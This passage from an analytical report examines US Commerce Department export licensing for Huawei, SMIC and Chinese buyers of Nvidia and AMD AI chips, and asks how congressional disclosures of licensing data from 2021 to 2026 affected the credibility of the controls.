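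The staff also argued that BIS itself must consider some EAR99 goods dangerous, because it denied EAR99 goods more often than any other category for listed Chinese companies in early 2022. The chart weakens this argument, because 15 of the 19 denials involved controlled items. Nine of those 15 also included EAR99 goods, but officials may have refused those nine because of the controlled items. At most four denials were for uncontrolled goods alone.

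The same counts suggest officials did distinguish between the two groups. BIS denied 15 of 130 applications that included controlled technology (12%) and 4 of 81 that did not (5%). These totals exclude returned applications, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee chart's notes do not divide by type of item.

CSET claims that officials rarely approve licenses for highly sensitive items, such as those controlled for national security reasons. But the review cites government statistics from August 2021 showing that officials approved more than 95% of requests to transfer such technology to China. The review has the better evidence, because CSET gives no figure and notes that BIS does not publish applications by sensitivity. However, the 95% figure may leave out returned applications, and it covers all Chinese buyers, not just Huawei and SMIC.

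Item-level data would settle much of this. Exporters must estimate quantity and value separately for each classification number on an application, so BIS already has the breakdown. A table of approved value by classification and reason for control, with separate rows for Huawei and SMIC, would show whether most of that value was for office furniture or chipmaking tools, without having to name any supplier. Only company-level records could confirm the speculation, mentioned in the review, that Qualcomm alone had a license to sell 4G chips to Huawei.

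### Do the dollar values exaggerate?

The approved dollar amounts almost certainly overstate what was shipped, since they are multi-year estimates and companies leave about half of all licenses unused. The review puts licensed exports of controlled items to China at $1.5 billion in 2021, a year in which BIS approved licenses worth $222 billion for companies on the Entity List. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller one excludes EAR99 goods and presumably foreign-made products that never passed through the United States. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the approved amounts as a measure of how much advanced American technology was shipped.

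Suppliers also need a license when a listed company is only an intermediary, or when it receives none of the items on the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a US company whose test equipment a foreign manufacturer will use to make products for Huawei. In the earlier touch sensor example, the American maker of the Malaysian plant's testing machine would need a license if it knew about the Huawei order, and the plant would need its own license to sell the sensors. The value of both the machine and the sensors would then count toward Huawei's total. BIS has not published how many licenses are of this kind, so it's impossible to tell how much they inflate the figures.

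These points are strong reasons not to treat $103 billion or $23 billion as sales, but they don't show whether BIS was too lenient. Approving a dangerous sale would be a mistake even if the customer later canceled the order.

BIS also objected that aggregate data leave out the conditions it attaches to licenses, such as limits on how a buyer may use an item. Conditions could make an approval much safer if someone can check that the buyer follows them. According to the review, US officers carried out an average of 55 end-use checks a year in China between 2016 and 2021, against roughly 4,000 active licenses, a ratio of less than 1.5%.

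A 2004 agreement with Beijing limits these visits. US officials must request a check within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years in other countries, and the check requires China's consent. More than 100 days can pass before the inspection, which gives a buyer time to hide a violation. Coonen called the agreement "an invitation for diversion". The staff recommended renegotiating it or, failing that, restricting exports further.

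A low rate of checks would matter less if BIS checked the riskiest shipments, and most of the ordinary goods probably need no inspection. But when BIS approved a sensitive item because the buyer promised to use it in a particular way, it usually could not find out whether the buyer had kept the promise.

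## How did the disclosures affect chip controls and their credibility?

The effect of a listing depends partly on its credibility, meaning whether exporters, allied governments, Beijing and Congress believe that it will restrict supply. A company that expects to lose its American suppliers will stockpile parts and look for replacements even before BIS refuses a license, but it has much less reason to if it expects approvals. The disclosures could have weakened the credibility of listings by showing how much BIS approved, or strengthened it by pushing BIS to become stricter.

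BIS did become stricter between 2022 and 2024, but most of the changes have likelier causes than the disclosures.

### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022, a year after the first release, BIS imposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China. Suppliers needed a license to send almost any item subject to US export rules to a Chinese factory if they knew it would help make advanced chips there. Processors counted as advanced at roughly 16 nanometers or smaller. License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial.

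The new rules largely removed the problem with the words "uniquely required" in SMIC's listing, because the test now depended on what the factory made. Suppose an American etching machine works equally well at 28 and 7 nanometers. Under the old wording, an application to sell it to SMIC arguably qualified for case-by-case review, but under the new rules the application faced a presumption of denial if the machine was going to a SMIC plant that made 14-nanometer chips.

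McCaul and Rubio asked for a 16-nanometer threshold in December 2020, ten months before the first release, so the idea did not come from the disclosures. The new rules also covered AI chips for Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List. The Huawei and SMIC figures may have made the old policy harder to defend, but the timing alone can't show that they caused the new one.

McCaul used the figures to question how BIS would apply the new controls. "Export control rules are only as strong as their licensing policy," he wrote to Raimondo in a letter that appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules*. He asked for every application under the new rules, including the item, buyer, value and decision, and for each department's recommendation in cases that reached the Operating Committee. He also asked about "is informed"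 letters, in which BIS privately tells a company it needs a license for particular exports, including why only some firms had received them. He set a deadline of 15 November 2022, but the committee received no new licensing data that year.

### The Huawei halt and the revoked licenses

At the end of January 2023, news organizations reported that BIS had stopped approving new licenses for Huawei. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Commerce Decision to Halt U.S. Critical Tech to CCP-Beholden Huawei*, McCaul called the reports "a positive step", cited the $60 billion in earlier approvals and urged a permanent halt. The committee published the second release a month later, so that release can't have caused the change. The first release may have contributed, and so may McCaul's letter of 13 January threatening subpoenas.

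The halt did less for the listing's credibility than a published rule would have, because the "below 5G" policy was still in effect a month later and existing licenses remained in force. Licenses usually last four years, so most of the Huawei licenses in the 2021 release would have stayed valid until late 2024 or early 2025 unless BIS revoked them.

By early July 2024, BIS had revoked eight Huawei-related licenses that year without naming the suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). Two of the suppliers were Intel and Qualcomm, which disclosed in May that Commerce had revoked licenses for some of their chips. A month earlier, Huawei had launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress had objected. The laptop seems more likely to have prompted the revocations than licensing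 totals from three years before, though those totals had helped make Huawei licenses a political issue.

### SMIC's 7-nanometer chip

In late August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made. BIS had written SMIC's listing to restrict production at 10 nanometers and below, so the phone looked like evidence that the controls had failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee inferred that SMIC had used US technology.

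That inference is very likely correct. American firms make machines for many steps in chip production, and Bloomberg reported in March 2024, citing unnamed people, that SMIC had used equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research. If so, SMIC probably needed a license under the foreign direct product rule to supply Huawei, regardless of how it had obtained the machines. Selling the chips without that license would have broken US rules.

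Whether BIS licensed the machines themselves is a separate question. SMIC could have obtained them in several ways:

- before its listing in December 2020, when it could buy much of this equipment without a license
- after the listing, under a license
- through an affiliate that BIS had not listed
- illegally, through smuggling or false statements about the buyer or the use

The aggregate data can't distinguish between these. The 2021 release doesn't identify which SMIC factories received the goods, and even the licenses for more tightly controlled items may have covered materials or spare parts. A machine that SMIC bought before the listing would not appear in the figures, and a license that a supplier obtained by lying would look like any other approval.

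TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, reported in 2022 that it had found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The machine had been on sale since July 2021, only seven months after SMIC's listing. Developing a manufacturing process usually takes years, so SMIC probably had the core of its production line before it needed licenses for American equipment. But phone chips require much more capacity than a niche mining product, and SMIC may have bought additional machines under license. Some of Bloomberg's sources said SMIC had acquired the American equipment before October 2022, which is consistent with purchases before the listing or under license afterward. Suppliers' records of each machine's delivery date, factory and license number would show when SMIC bought it and whether the purchase was licensed.

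Huawei also obtained advanced chips without SMIC, using a shell company to order potentially millions of them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that their advanced chips needed a license unless they had carried out certain checks. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in July 2026 that the Trump administration had undermined this safeguard by no longer enforcing the worldwide license requirement it depended on. Sales through an undetected shell company don't appear in Huawei's licensing figures, so even a very low approval rate would not have shown that the controls were working.

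### Annual reports to Congress

The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which took up McCaul's first request, makes the report annual. The report covers buyers on the Entity List and on the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of military buyers. The Commerce Department must provide details of each application, including the item's classification, reason for control and estimated value. It must also report the date, location and result of end-use checks.

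With these details, the two committees that receive the report could calculate how much of the approved value was for controlled technology and how much for ordinary goods. But the law does not require Commerce to report how much companies shipped, what conditions BIS attached or how each department voted, so the committees would have to ask separately whether a sale went ahead or whether Commerce had overruled Defense.

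According to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025), committee leaders could already request all the information the law gives Congress. But the data should now arrive without a request, whereas McCaul had waited more than six months for the first batch. All of it stays confidential except the aggregate statistics, which the law doesn't require anyone to publish.

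The first report was due in August 2026. Neither BIS nor the committees appear to have announced its delivery, but BIS could have submitted it confidentially.

### The AI chip licenses

On 19 November 2026 the committee released records of licenses for AI chips. The new law would probably not have covered many of these licenses, because BIS controls AI chips by performance and requires a license even when the Chinese buyer is on neither list.

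In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The following month, BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) lists the conditions. Exporters had to show that US customers would not face delays and that the computing power sent to China would not exceed half of that shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory had to test every shipment, and exporters had to confirm that the chips would not go to restricted military users.

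Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, dates the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026. The committee called the disclosure the most detailed in the history of the Export Control Reform Act, and it was far more specific than the 2021 release.

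| | October 2021 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Broad categories | Nvidia and AMD AI chips, by model |
| Suppliers | Not named | Named |
| Buyers | Only Huawei and SMIC named | Individual buyers named |
| Amounts | Dollar totals | Number of chips, by buyer |
| Shipping status | Not given | "Approved, not shipped" on 11 May 2026 |

BIS may have capped the number of chips each supplier could sell to each buyer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists nine amounts that BIS approved for particular buyers, and seven of them are exactly 75,000 chips. Those seven include Nvidia's sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD's sales to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia had applied to sell 445,000 chips to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

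BIS approved about 26% of the chips that companies requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, saw this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But if BIS had a fixed cap, the rate is weak evidence of how strict it was, because Nvidia could have lowered the rate by requesting twice as many chips, without changing the number that Tencent could buy. Some applications for the other 2.6 million chips may still have been pending rather than denied.

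As in 2021, approval did not mean that the goods had shipped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who leads BIS, told the committee in July, "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far." Sales then increased, and Nvidia said on 17 November that H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in China in one quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved for both suppliers.

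Nvidia also said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company announced this two days before the committee published the records, so the publication did not cause the stop.

Critics focused on the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. But Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, notes that the Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and that some of the buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

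The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named two "fake companies", Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions, a kind of check that reporters could not have made with the 2021 data. According to the committee, every application rated the risk of diversion as low. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales through either company, and said only that it would be a tremendous concern if it had.

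Inquisitr also reports replies from BIS, Nvidia and AMD. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with US export laws. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

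### Who still believed in the controls?

Members of Congress from both parties distrusted BIS. McCaul said BIS had to reform before Congress gave it more money, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, although Raimondo had said it needed the money for enforcement. After the November release, Meeks said BIS seemed to have approved advanced chips "with little scrutiny". In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licenses for exports of certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026). The earlier disclosures gave critics their figures, but the H200 decision, made just before the vote, is a more immediate explanation for it.

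Exporters already knew how BIS had treated their own applications, so Congress may have learned more from the totals than exporters did. Applications for China as a whole fell in 2022, which suggests that suppliers did not take the first release as a sign that approval was easy, though applications may have fallen for other reasons. Suppliers also learned from the 2024 revocations that BIS could withdraw a license they already held.

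More disclosure may discourage applications. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer at Foley Hoag, predicted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) that the new annual reports would make exporters more cautious, because Congress could investigate companies named in them or the details could leak. He also expected BIS to take longer over applications it had to report. Delays can restrict trade even when BIS eventually approves a sale, because a buyer who can get a similar product from another country may not wait. In June 2026 Meeks proposed that BIS report how many applications it had received, put on hold and referred to other departments, according to a text published by the House Rules Committee (2026). These figures would make delays visible without naming any company.

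Allied governments had reason to object if Washington asked them to restrict their own firms while it licensed American ones. The Netherlands and Japan still tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after the first disclosure, but they may have done so because of their own security concerns or American pressure, whatever they thought of BIS licensing. McCaul was still calling for agreements that would hold allies to the same legal requirements as the United States.

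Beijing's behavior is also hard to interpret. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said H200 sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. Beijing may have considered the supply of American chips unreliable, since it would have had less reason to keep Chinese companies from buying them if it expected a steady supply. It could equally have been protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition.
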